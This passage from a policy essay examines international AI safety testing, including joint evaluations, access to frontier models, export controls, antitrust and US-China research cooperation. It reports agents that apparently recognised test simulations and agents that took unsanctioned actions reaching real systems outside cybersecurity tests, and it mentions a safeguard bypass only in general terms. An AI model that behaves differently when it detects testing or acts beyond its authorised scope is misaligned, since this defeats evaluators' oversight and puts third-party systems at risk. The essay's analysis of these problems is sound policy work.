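The American institute led the pilot but did not take part in the exercise on agents, though the laboratories used a version of Cybench that it had written. Japan's role is less clear, because *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names Japan among the leaders of the agent exercise.

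Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for that exercise, but Singapore ran them and set the scoring method. Kiswahili, which Kenya's staff reviewed, was one of the languages in which the automatic judges were least reliable. Adan and colleagues argue that a country in this position takes part without gaining the ability to test independently. Their evidence comes from published documents, which may leave out some of the work, and they accept that Kenya and Canada may have chosen their roles. Still, a country that has never run the test would have to accept other countries' results on trust. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

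### What a recognised test would have to settle in advance

To accept each other's results, governments would have to turn the Network's advice on settings, marking and human checks into fixed requirements. They would also need to agree on the prompts, approved translations, maximum answer length, and how to count repeated attempts and handle ambiguous cases. For agents, the laboratories should share the whole test environment and first prove that every task in it can be solved.

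Prompts are the hardest item on this list to standardise. A common prompt may understate what a model can do, while results from refined prompts depend on the skill of the staff who write them. A recognised test could require two scores, one from a fixed prompt and one after a set number of hours spent refining the prompt.

A written protocol would still miss faults like those in the pilot, which the teams found only by comparing results. Laboratories in other fields check for such faults through proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends every laboratory the same sample and compares their results. For AI, the sample could be a fixed open-weight model. A laboratory whose score was more than, say, two points from the agreed value would have to find out why before other countries accepted its certificates. Singapore's first GSM8K result would have failed this check, and its corrected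 result would have passed.

Governments could also treat results near the pass mark as undecided. If laboratories usually agree to within two points and the pass mark is 80, a score between 78 and 82 would go to a second laboratory. A developer would then gain little by looking for a laboratory that might give it one more point.

### What they could not settle

A certificate applies only to the version of a model that the laboratory tested. The three institutes in the pilot could all download Llama 3.1, but a company that offers a closed model as an online service can update it between one country's test and another's. Governments could require the company to keep the tested version available and to seek a new test after major changes, though they would have to decide which changes are major. Tests also become less useful as models improve. A model that already scores 96% on GSM8K has almost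 no room to show improvement.

The more exactly governments define a test, the easier it is for a developer to train a model to pass it. Governments could keep a large pool of questions secret and let each laboratory draw its own sample, but different samples give different scores. With 156 questions, the margin of error would be about eight points, and reducing it to two points would take roughly 2,500. Someone would also have to write the questions, translate them and keep them secret.

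Some agents in the 2025 exercise appeared to detect that they were in a simulation. Reviewers noticed this in at least two English transcripts from the larger agent and five from the smaller. One agent, asked to create a fake identity and apply for a US Social Security number, did so and then described the exercise as a simulation that users should handle responsibly. More realistic tools would make this rarer, but in some cases the tools did not seem to be the cause.

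If a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested, laboratories that follow the same protocol can all get the same wrong result, and comparing more laboratories would not expose the error. Regulators would need evidence from outside the tests, such as reports of what certified models have done in real use. A recognition agreement could oblige its members to share those reports and to suspend a certificate if the reports contradict it.

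## What keeps safety researchers in different countries apart

Two laboratories can compare results only if both are allowed to test the same model and share their findings. The Network's first joint exercise met both conditions because it used a model that anyone can download. The most capable models are closed, and researchers who want to study them across borders face barriers from company policy, export rules, secrecy, competition law and the differing purposes of their institutes.

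### Access to the models

A frontier developer usually decides which outsiders may test a model before release. Each test takes up the company's engineers' time and often requires a version of the model with some safeguards switched off, so the company has little reason to repeat it for ten governments. Most members of the Network rely on what the British and American institutes choose to tell them.

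Even the British institute's access to new models is insecure. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations that had examined Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before release. But Anthropic did not let it test Mythos 5.1 before the launch on 1 September, although similar American organisations had access, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that the institute would not get OpenAI's and Anthropic's next models. The White House had asked the companies to hold the models back from British testers until American officials had reviewed them.

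British ministers' diplomacy succeeded in October, when the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, without naming them all. Asked how long this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

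Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such guarantees would deal with a White House veto, but Britain would need a law to deal with a company that refuses access. Narayan has not ruled out such a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. If Britain used a law like this to demand a model that Washington had told a company to withhold, the company would have to break one country's rules.

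Governments have solved a similar conflict over police requests for emails. A 2018 American law lets the United States agree with another country that each side's police may request emails directly from the other's companies, and the agreement with Britain took effect in 2022. A similar agreement for AI could commit each government to let its companies admit the other's testers.

### Foreign nationals and the June directive

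On 12 June 2026 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (RUSI, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including the company's own employees. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

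The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after it imposed them (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Some American organisations had already received approval to use Mythos 5 again, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners.

The order affected research teams as well as customers. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, noted that many of Anthropic's foreign staff would be unable to work with the models. The order's wording also covered British government testers, although they had already examined both models. SC Magazine UK reported that Legion, a legal AI start-up, sued on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access.

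The order followed safety research at Amazon. Researchers there had found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. Whether or not that is true, companies and their partners have a reason to report less if reporting a weakness can lead a government to pull a product the same evening.

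Anthropic responded with a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the American government earlier access to important models, and staff and computing power for joint research. These steps met the government's concern about the model, but they would not help Anthropic tell a British safety researcher from any other foreign user if the government issued a similar order.

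### Export control

The directive applied an old idea, the "deemed export," to a new product. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Prosecutors have used such rules against academics. In 2008 a jury convicted J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, after he let graduate students from China and Iran work with restricted data from an air force drone project. He received a four-year sentence.

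The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the June order as the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model. It warns that foreign staff could trigger a deemed export without logging in to a controlled model, if their company's software forwards their requests to it. A testing institute with an international staff would have to check all its own tools for such connections.

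Export controls generally exempt published research, which protects most ordinary science but does little for the findings that need the most careful handling. Suppose a researcher in California discovers a trick that makes several models help with cyberattacks. She should not publish it, but if it counts as controlled technology, she may need a licence to send it privately to a colleague in Seoul, even though publishing it would generally not require one.

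In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a general rule to control exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. A general rule would have given companies notice. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer who spoke to SC Magazine UK, contrasts the June order with the controls on semiconductors, which generally set out restrictions in advance so that companies can plan around them.

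The United States has also relaxed its export rules for close allies. Since September 2024, approved companies and agencies in Australia and Britain have been able to trade most American defence goods and know-how without individual licences, except for technologies on an exclusion list. A similar exemption could cover named staff at public AI institutes, but Kenya, which belongs to the Network and has no comparable defence pact with Washington, would find it harder to get one.

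### Secrecy

American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone creates it, so an AI company cannot easily check whether its model gives any away. From 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, tested Anthropic's models for this. It then gave the company a list of warning signs without the secrets behind them. Anthropic used the list to train a filter that recognises dangerous conversations about nuclear technology, and reported 96% accuracy in early tests. Britain can receive some of the secrets themselves under a 1958 treaty, but the other members of the Network have no equally close nuclear agreement with Washington.

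Commercial secrecy can also keep researchers apart. An institute that tests an unreleased model learns things the developer's rivals would like to know, and it usually has to promise confidentiality. In January 2026 a British minister declined to say which developers had given Britain's institute their latest models before release, so researchers abroad may not know which results to ask for. Very few details are public about how members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, exchange information, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025).

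One remedy is hardware that runs a test without showing the model to the tester or the test questions to the company. OpenMined, a non-profit, tried this with Anthropic and the British institute in 2024, using a small stand-in model and harmless questions. The pilot showed that the method can work, but frontier models are far larger, and companies would still have to trust the hardware.

A finding can also be dangerous in itself. In 2011 a Dutch team led by Ron Fouchier made a strain of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked that the published papers leave out the key methods and that only people who needed the details receive them. Nobody had a workable system for deciding who those people were, and in March 2012 the board backed publication of revised versions. The Dutch government meanwhile required Fouchier to get an export licence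 before sending his paper to an American journal. AI researchers who want to warn foreign colleagues about a new attack method face the same choice between publishing and improvising, because the Network has not published a procedure for sharing such findings in confidence.

### Competition law

Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to limit competition, and in the United States a company that wins a private case can collect three times its losses. Felstead lists forms of safety co-operation, from exchanging incident reports to pausing development together. He argues that the mere possibility of a case may deter companies from co-operating, even where their fears have little legal basis.

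Suppose, for illustration, that a joint test is worth $20 million to a laboratory, and its lawyers see a 1% chance of losing an antitrust case over $1 billion of damage. If the damages are tripled, the expected cost is $30 million, so the laboratory stays out. An American law on joint research limits liability to the actual damage for companies that notify the authorities in advance. That lowers the expected cost to $10 million, so the test becomes worth doing.

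The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Customers lose nothing if two laboratories swap descriptions of an attack on their models, but an agreement to delay their next models restricts what customers can buy, and a safety motive may not protect the laboratories from liability. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding kept buildings safe. Regulators also have reason to be suspicious, because rivals who agree on a level of safety may agree on a low one. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum.

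American companies have had no official guidance on collaborating with competitors since December 2024, when the competition authorities withdrew their guidelines. These had described safety zones, meaning co-operation that the authorities would not normally challenge. According to *The “Safety” Cartel* in AI Central, a commentator's newsletter, the authorities asked in February 2026 for views on a replacement but had not issued one by the summer. One think tank suggested a safe zone for joint research by companies with up to 25% of a market, but the three leading laboratories together would probably exceed that share.

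OpenAI and Anthropic showed in 2025 that some co-operation is possible anyway. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and both published the results that August. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some factual tests, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more and made more mistakes. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to its models for allegedly breaking its terms of service, but said it would still allow safety testing.

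No competition authority is known to have objected. But the exercise carried about as little legal risk as co-operation between rivals can, because the companies compared products already on sale and did not agree on prices or release dates. Both companies are also American, so the exercise provides little evidence about whether a laboratory in Paris or Beijing could join.

The plan for a standards body is legally bolder. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). Other details are less certain. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives the body's reported name and says the companies modelled it on FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulator. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic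 AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cites unnamed people who said the body would have no government oversight and might start by the end of the year or early in 2027.

The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA by approving its rules and hearing appeals against its penalties, and such supervision helps shield a self-regulator from competition cases. In 1963 the Supreme Court found the New York Stock Exchange liable for ordering its members to cut their telephone lines to an outside dealer without giving him a hearing, partly because the commission had no power to review the order. A private AI body that kept a smaller rival's model off the market could be in the same position. The three companies may start sooner by avoiding oversight, but they would give up some of their best legal protection.

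*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a Senate bill from Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff that would create a narrow exemption for laboratories that share information about threats. Sharing this information is the least risky kind of co-operation, so the bill would mostly remove doubt. It would not bind the European Commission or any other foreign authority, so a company sharing warnings across borders would still need legal advice in each country.

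### Outside testers without legal protection

Independent researchers often test models without an agreement with the developer. Many companies' terms forbid bypassing safeguards, which safety testers have to attempt. The company can close the tester's account or sue, and in some cases prosecutors may treat the testing as a computer crime. In December 2023 the film artist Reid Southen showed that Midjourney's image generator would produce near copies of scenes from well-known films, and the company banned him.

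In 2022, the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop companies from suing, and it is unclear how far it covers tests for bias or harmful advice. It also does not bind prosecutors in other countries. A researcher in one country who tests a model developed in a second and hosted in a third could have to comply with three sets of computer crime laws.

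*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asked companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Companies have mostly preferred programmes for particular kinds of findings. After the June directive, Anthropic opened one for people who find ways past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

A developer's promise to testers would not cover harm to anyone else. Between 25 and 28 July the British institute ran 122 cybersecurity tests on agents built on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions. eWeek reports that agents went outside the tests and reached real systems, although the institute found that no harm resulted. The owner of such a system may live in a third country and has promised the testers nothing. Only that country's law could protect the testers, and it would have to balance their work against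 the owner's right to compensation.

### Different mandates

Institutes with the same access may also want to study different things. When Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They gave it a new team on criminal misuse, which works with the Home Office, according to the statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). The EU's AI Office enforces a law that is partly about fundamental rights. A researcher who wanted to test whether language models treat loan applicants unfairly might find a partner in Brussels but probably not at the British institute.

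Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes the change as a turn away from safety to match new American priorities, but the contrast is easy to exaggerate. Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The July tests, in which agents acted without permission, also concerned safety in the older sense.

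An institute's mandate can affect what it tests. In September 2025 the American centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that measured, among other things, how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. Institutes elsewhere may well agree with the results but could not easily adopt the test as neutral science. The Network's members have therefore worked mostly on methods of measurement, which institutes with different aims can share.

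### Different meanings of "incident"

Researchers in different countries could learn a lot by pooling incident reports, if the reports described the same kind of event. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, contrasts AI with nuclear safety, where the IAEA gives countries a common vocabulary for classifying events. AI harms are harder to classify. His examples include a model that copies itself out of a laboratory but fails to improve itself, and psychological harm that builds up slowly in vulnerable users.

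Official incident reports might omit instructive failures, such as the case of the OpenAI agent that reached Australia's Medicare portal. California's frontier law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Under the EU AI Act, serious incidents include serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An agent that enters a government system, reads files without sensitive data and hurts nobody might fall outside both laws' definitions, in which case researchers would find little about it in either set of official reports.

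The OECD proposed a common reporting framework with 29 criteria in 2025, but governments do not have to use it. Laboratories also lack a shared way to rate severity. After the June directive, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for methods of bypassing safeguards. The scale would score how much new ability a method gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Fable 5 bypass would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things. A government might not accept a scale written by the companies it regulates, so officials would have to help write it.

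Countries can disagree even when they share a good scale. In March 2011, French nuclear regulators rated the Fukushima accident 6 on the seven-point international scale while Japan still rated it 4. Japan eventually raised its rating to 7. The shared scale at least made it clear that the two countries disagreed about how severe the accident was.

To make progress before definitions are settled, Mengesha suggests that a public authority write a set of scenarios and that laboratories, cloud providers and government agencies each file a plan stating how they would respond and what would trigger that response. Officials could then compare the plans and find the gaps before a crisis. Nobody has tried this for AI, and companies may resist written commitments that limit their freedom later.

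### Which obstacles governments could remove

Governments could settle several of these matters by agreement, because no country would give up much. They could adopt one definition of a reportable incident, promise not to prosecute each other's good-faith testers, and publish joint advice on which safety information rival companies may share. Licence exemptions for named researchers would take more political effort, but the defence exemption for Australia and Britain shows that the United States will grant them to countries it trusts.

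Other obstacles will remain until better tools exist. Companies need a quick way to confirm that a user is an approved researcher, or another order like June's will shut out approved researchers along with everyone else. Institutes need ways to test closed models with secret questions at full scale, and to pass on dangerous findings without publishing them. Governments can fund this work, and could start with the institutes that already have secret information and access to the models.

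Agreements and tools will do least where the parties want different things. Each institute a developer admits adds to the risk of a leak or an unfavorable report just before a launch. The United States has reason to protect its companies' lead and to worry about helping a rival. Legislatures will keep giving their institutes different jobs, as they are entitled to. All three problems affect access to unreleased models. Britain lost access but regained it within weeks because the British and American governments are close allies and Britain's institute has skills that American companies and officials value. Most other countries cannot offer as much in return, so they will probably need either a market large enough to back a legal demand, as the EU has, or a share in the results of someone else's tests.

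## What rival states could study together

Britain regained access to American models because the two governments are allies. The United States and China are not, so their scientists need subjects for joint research that neither government minds the other learning about.

Rival states have few safety subjects they could study together because much safety research is dual-use, meaning its results can also make AI systems more capable or more dangerous. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model on the ratings. This makes models less likely to give harmful answers and much better as products. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

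Joint work can reveal secrets, since judging whether a model could help attack a power grid requires knowing something about the grid. It can also let a hostile partner do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a concealed way in) in software that both sides use.

### Four risks

Supporters of joint research reply that the danger depends on the subject. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) ask whether work on a topic could make the most advanced systems more capable, help the rival more than one's own country, expose secrets about other strategic technology, or give the partner a chance to do harm.

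The first two questions are easy to confuse. Suppose the leading country's best model scores 100 on some scale and its rival's scores 80. A joint method that adds 10 to both leaves the gap at 20 but raises the most advanced system to 110. A method that adds 2 to the leader's model and 12 to the rival's raises the most advanced system only to 102 but halves the gap. A government that mainly fears uncontrollable AI should worry more about the first method, while one that mainly fears its rival should worry more about the second.

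Bucknall and colleagues applied these questions to verification, shared protocols, infrastructure and evaluation. They judged verification and protocols less challenging to study together, but did not rule out the others.

### Subject by subject

Verification research develops ways to confirm claims, such as a company's statement of how much computing power it used to train a model. Nobody learns how to train a better model by confirming that total. The parties can also limit a check to facts they have agreed to reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, for example, states could fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Joint development is especially useful here because a government is more likely to trust a tool that its own engineers helped to build.

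The risks are that inspectors in a data centre might learn about its chips and security, and that a partner might build a flaw into the verification tools so it can fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

Protocols are written procedures and definitions, such as what counts as an AI incident, how to judge a company's safety plan, or how to keep a model's weights secure. They carry little technical risk because they mostly record what both sides already know, and neither side needs access to the other's models. The danger is political, because a state can use standards to its own advantage. Bucknall and colleagues say that Chinese organisations have pushed favourable standards through the International Telecommunication Union and that China then enforced them on foreign companies operating there, but they regard such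 abuse as the exception.

Evaluation is harder to share because the techniques that testers use to draw out a model's best performance can also help a developer improve a product. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised scores on many tests, and some reasoning models now have that instruction built in. A rival could also use a good test of hacking ability to train its own models to hack. Tests for false or biased answers carry much less risk.

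*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more optimistic than Bucknall and colleagues, whom it cites. It lists some risk evaluations, along with verification and risk-management standards, as areas where competitors lose little by working together. The two positions are compatible if rivals choose the tests carefully. The risk of sharing infrastructure also varies, since a shared program for running tests reveals little, but a shared computing cluster could train almost any model.

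Bucknall and colleagues do not assess interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, but their questions suggest a mixed answer about whether it suits joint research. Scientists from rival countries can study open-weight models without revealing secrets or exposing their own systems to sabotage. The effect on capability is less clear, because interpretability research can also inform the design of new models. Researchers developing H3, a type of language model introduced in 2022, used tasks inspired by interpretability research to find out what earlier designs lacked.

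Alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as people intend, carries the greatest risk of improving a rival's capabilities, as the human feedback example shows. But Bucknall and colleagues did not set out to weigh benefits, which could be large here. Suppose an accident in a rival's laboratory would do a country 100 units of harm, and sharing a training method would cut the chance of one from 10% to 4%. Sharing would then reduce the expected harm by 6 units. If the method also strengthened the rival enough to do the country 4 units of harm, the country should still share it, but not if that harm were 8 units. Governments have no reliable way to estimate either the benefit or the harm of sharing, so many will refuse.

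### What Washington and Moscow shared

The United States made a similar choice about nuclear weapons in the early 1960s, when it shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These locks prevent unauthorised detonation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, both sides saw the benefit of preventing an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. American officials kept their warhead designs secret, and in the 1990s they reportedly refused to give China similar help. The precedent is weaker for alignment training, which can make a model more capable, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful.

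Rival states have studied verification together before. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists each measured the size of a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The Americans buried a cable near the bomb and timed how fast the shock wave crushed it, which let them estimate the explosion's power without seeing the warhead. The results helped both governments agree in 1990 on how to check compliance with a 1974 treaty that limited the size of tests.

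PONARS Eurasia's *Doomed to Cooperate* traces the laboratory exchanges of the 1990s to these experiments. The exchanges began in 1992, after the collapse of the Soviet Union had left thousands of weapons and a great deal of nuclear material at risk, and lasted two decades, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation*. Scientists who had spent their careers designing weapons to use against each other's countries worked together on basic science, and then on keeping the Russian stockpile safe.

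In *Epilogue*, Hecker (2023) describes joint science as the source of the trust that made the security work possible. He directed the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos and helped lead the exchanges. He says Russia had no serious nuclear accident, nobody stole a weapon, and neither side compromised its national security information. His account carries weight because he was there, but he is also defending his own work. Nobody can know what would have happened without the exchanges, and successful spying might have gone undetected.

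Trust between the scientists was not enough to keep the exchanges going. After the Ukraine crisis began in February 2014, the American and Russian governments refused to authorise meetings between their weapons scientists. The United States was still willing to cooperate on security but not on science or nuclear energy, while Russia wanted to cooperate on science and had lost interest in security work at its own sites. Hecker complains that each government treated what the other wanted as a favour.

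Earlier attempts had failed faster. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American defence research organisation CNA, includes President Eisenhower's 1955 proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air. Moscow rejected it within two weeks, though the Open Skies Treaty adopted much the same idea 37 years later. A pause in nuclear testing lasted from 1958 to 1961, then broke down partly because neither side was sure it could detect cheating.

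### What has changed

| Condition | Nuclear laboratories, 1990s | American and Chinese AI research, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides feared the same thing | Yes, chiefly stolen weapons and material | Partly |
| Safety work was separable from the dangerous technology | Mostly | Yes for protocols and much verification; rarely for alignment training |
| Rivalry was easing | Yes | No |
| Governments employed the experts | Yes | Companies employ many of them |
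| Governments supported the exchange | Until 2014 | Unofficial talks continue; the official dialogue is new |

The most important difference is probably that rivalry had eased. Russia's laboratories were short of money in the 1990s, and few Americans expected them to pull ahead. Chinese AI companies are trying to catch up and are already close.

The two countries also disagree about how near the danger is. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) argues that American companies expect AI to start improving itself rapidly soon, while Chinese companies, which have less computing power, think this is a long way off. Chinese officials worry more about political unrest, chatbots that make users dependent, and harm to children. Chan sees some overlap in concerns about cyberattacks and runaway systems.

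Some prominent Chinese scientists share the American fears. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, as saying that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Yao helps lead China's AI safety institute, founded in June 2025. Scientists' warnings are not government policy, however, and MIRI has a reason to collect them because its draft treaty depends on Chinese support.

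The split between companies and governments matters because scientists at a state laboratory need only their own government's permission, while an AI company also has to worry about its competitors, including those at home. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* lists the lack of private-sector involvement among the weaknesses of the new official dialogue.

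### What scientists have done since 2023

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), the best-known unofficial exchange, bring together senior scientists from China and the West. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. The Beijing statement recommended red lines, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. In Venice the participants called AI safety a "global public good" and named verification as a subject for joint research. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a list of participants, shows that Yao signed the first three statements and that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, signed those from Beijing and Venice.

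Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the meetings to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. It credits Pugwash with influencing several treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The AI dialogues have not yet had a comparable effect, but they are only three years old, and the first of those treaties came six years after the first Pugwash meeting.

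Other exchanges get less attention. R. David Edelman, who spoke in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), has spent seven years in one "track II" dialogue, meaning talks between experts who do not represent their governments. In 2024 *Science* published a warning about extreme AI risks whose authors included Hinton and three leading Chinese academics, among them Yao. The 2026 Singapore Consensus had contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. It added a fourth research area to the three in the 2025 version, on preparing society for misuse and failures that prevention does not stop.

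These documents mostly agree on what to study, but joint research papers are better evidence of shared work, and they are common. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Across AI subfields, American and Chinese authors account for the largest share of international collaboration, about 12.4%, according to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026).

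The trend is less clear. International collaboration in machine learning fell sharply between 2020 and 2024. For computer science as a whole, *The Impact of International Collaborations with Highly Publishing Countries in Computer Science* (2025) found that the yearly number of papers written jointly among the United States, the EU and China has stayed flat. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), which covers nearly 500,000 papers up to 2021, found that American papers increasingly had Chinese co-authors, while the Chinese rate of collaboration with Americans had declined since 2017.

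The joint share of American papers can rise while the joint share of Chinese papers falls if China's output grows faster. Suppose each country publishes 1,000 papers, 100 of them joint. If joint papers rise to 150 while American output rises to 1,200 and Chinese output to 2,000, the American share rises from 10% to 12.5% and the Chinese share falls to 7.5%. A falling share does not necessarily mean that scientists are cutting ties. The actual counts largely predate the disputes of 2026, and none of them shows whether joint papers gave either country a military advantage.

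### Narrow agreements at the Security Council

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made three proposals to a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He called for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also called for systems that let states assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments, and for common standards for testing models, with a way to notify other countries of serious incidents.

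Most of this fits the subjects that Bucknall and colleagues favour. Assessing frontier models is the difficult part because it could require sharing the most sensitive evaluations. A ban on AI-designed biological weapons would not require exchanging secrets, and American and Chinese experts have already agreed on a related issue. In February, NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly stated that nobody should ever create mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules.

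A ban would add little unless states could check compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already outlaws biological weapons but has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. Joint work on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which the Singapore Consensus recommends, would do more than a ban to stop a terrorist group, though it would not stop a government that makes its own DNA.

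### Leaks and delay

American sceptics think China would exploit even narrow co-operation. On 8 September the National Security Agency and two other American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a rival's model. They said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Beijing called the accusation groundless. If true, the accusation is good evidence of how some Chinese companies behave, but weaker evidence against joint research. A company can distil a model through ordinary customer accounts, and it would learn little about building models from a shared definition of an incident.

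Leaks through people are a more serious worry, because scientists who work together for years learn things from each other that no protocol lists. A subject that seems harmless now may also become sensitive later, as nuclear physics did, which is a good reason to review the list of safe subjects regularly.

Chinese sceptics have reason to worry about leaks too. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials value safety talks partly for what they reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. An official in Beijing could reasonably take this as an admission that the talks are a source of intelligence.

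Each side also suspects the other of using safety to gain time. Eleven days before he spoke at the Security Council, Amodei published an essay urging American laboratories to slow down. He also wanted to preserve the American lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and stopping distillation. In *لماذا تختلف أمريكا والصين حول مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, Olcott, Leahy and colleagues quote Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, whose department takes part in unofficial talks with Americans. Xiao said that Chinese safety experts were disappointed and that the essay made the room for co-operation look smaller. To Chinese companies, a slowdown that keeps the United States ahead looks like a way to stop them from catching up.

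Americans fear that China will offer talks in exchange for chips. At the official talks in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent foreign policy officials who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argues that practical co-operation should continue alongside competition. In the Chinese version, published on the website of CISS, her research centre at Tsinghua, she says the main obstacle is now political and asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions before a dialogue. American sceptics would see this as the delay they fear, because Washington would have to hold back controls in return for a meeting.

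Joint research need not involve that trade, since scientists can agree on a definition while their governments continue to restrict chips. Delays in the joint work would do more harm if legislatures postponed their own rules until it was finished, as the EU did when its standards were late. The choice of subject also affects what is left if one side withdraws, as both did in 2014. Each country could still use a shared definition of an incident on its own, but they would argue over who owned the machines in a shared computing cluster.

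## Can a state check that others keep an agreement?

American and Soviet scientists learned to measure each other's nuclear explosions, but inspectors have less to measure with AI. An agreement might cover how much computing a company used to train a model, which tests it ran, how people use the model, and whether the company reported incidents. A large training run needs a building full of machines, and outsiders can find the building. Tests and everyday use leave only computer records, which the company holds. Sometimes only a few employees and the victim know about an incident.

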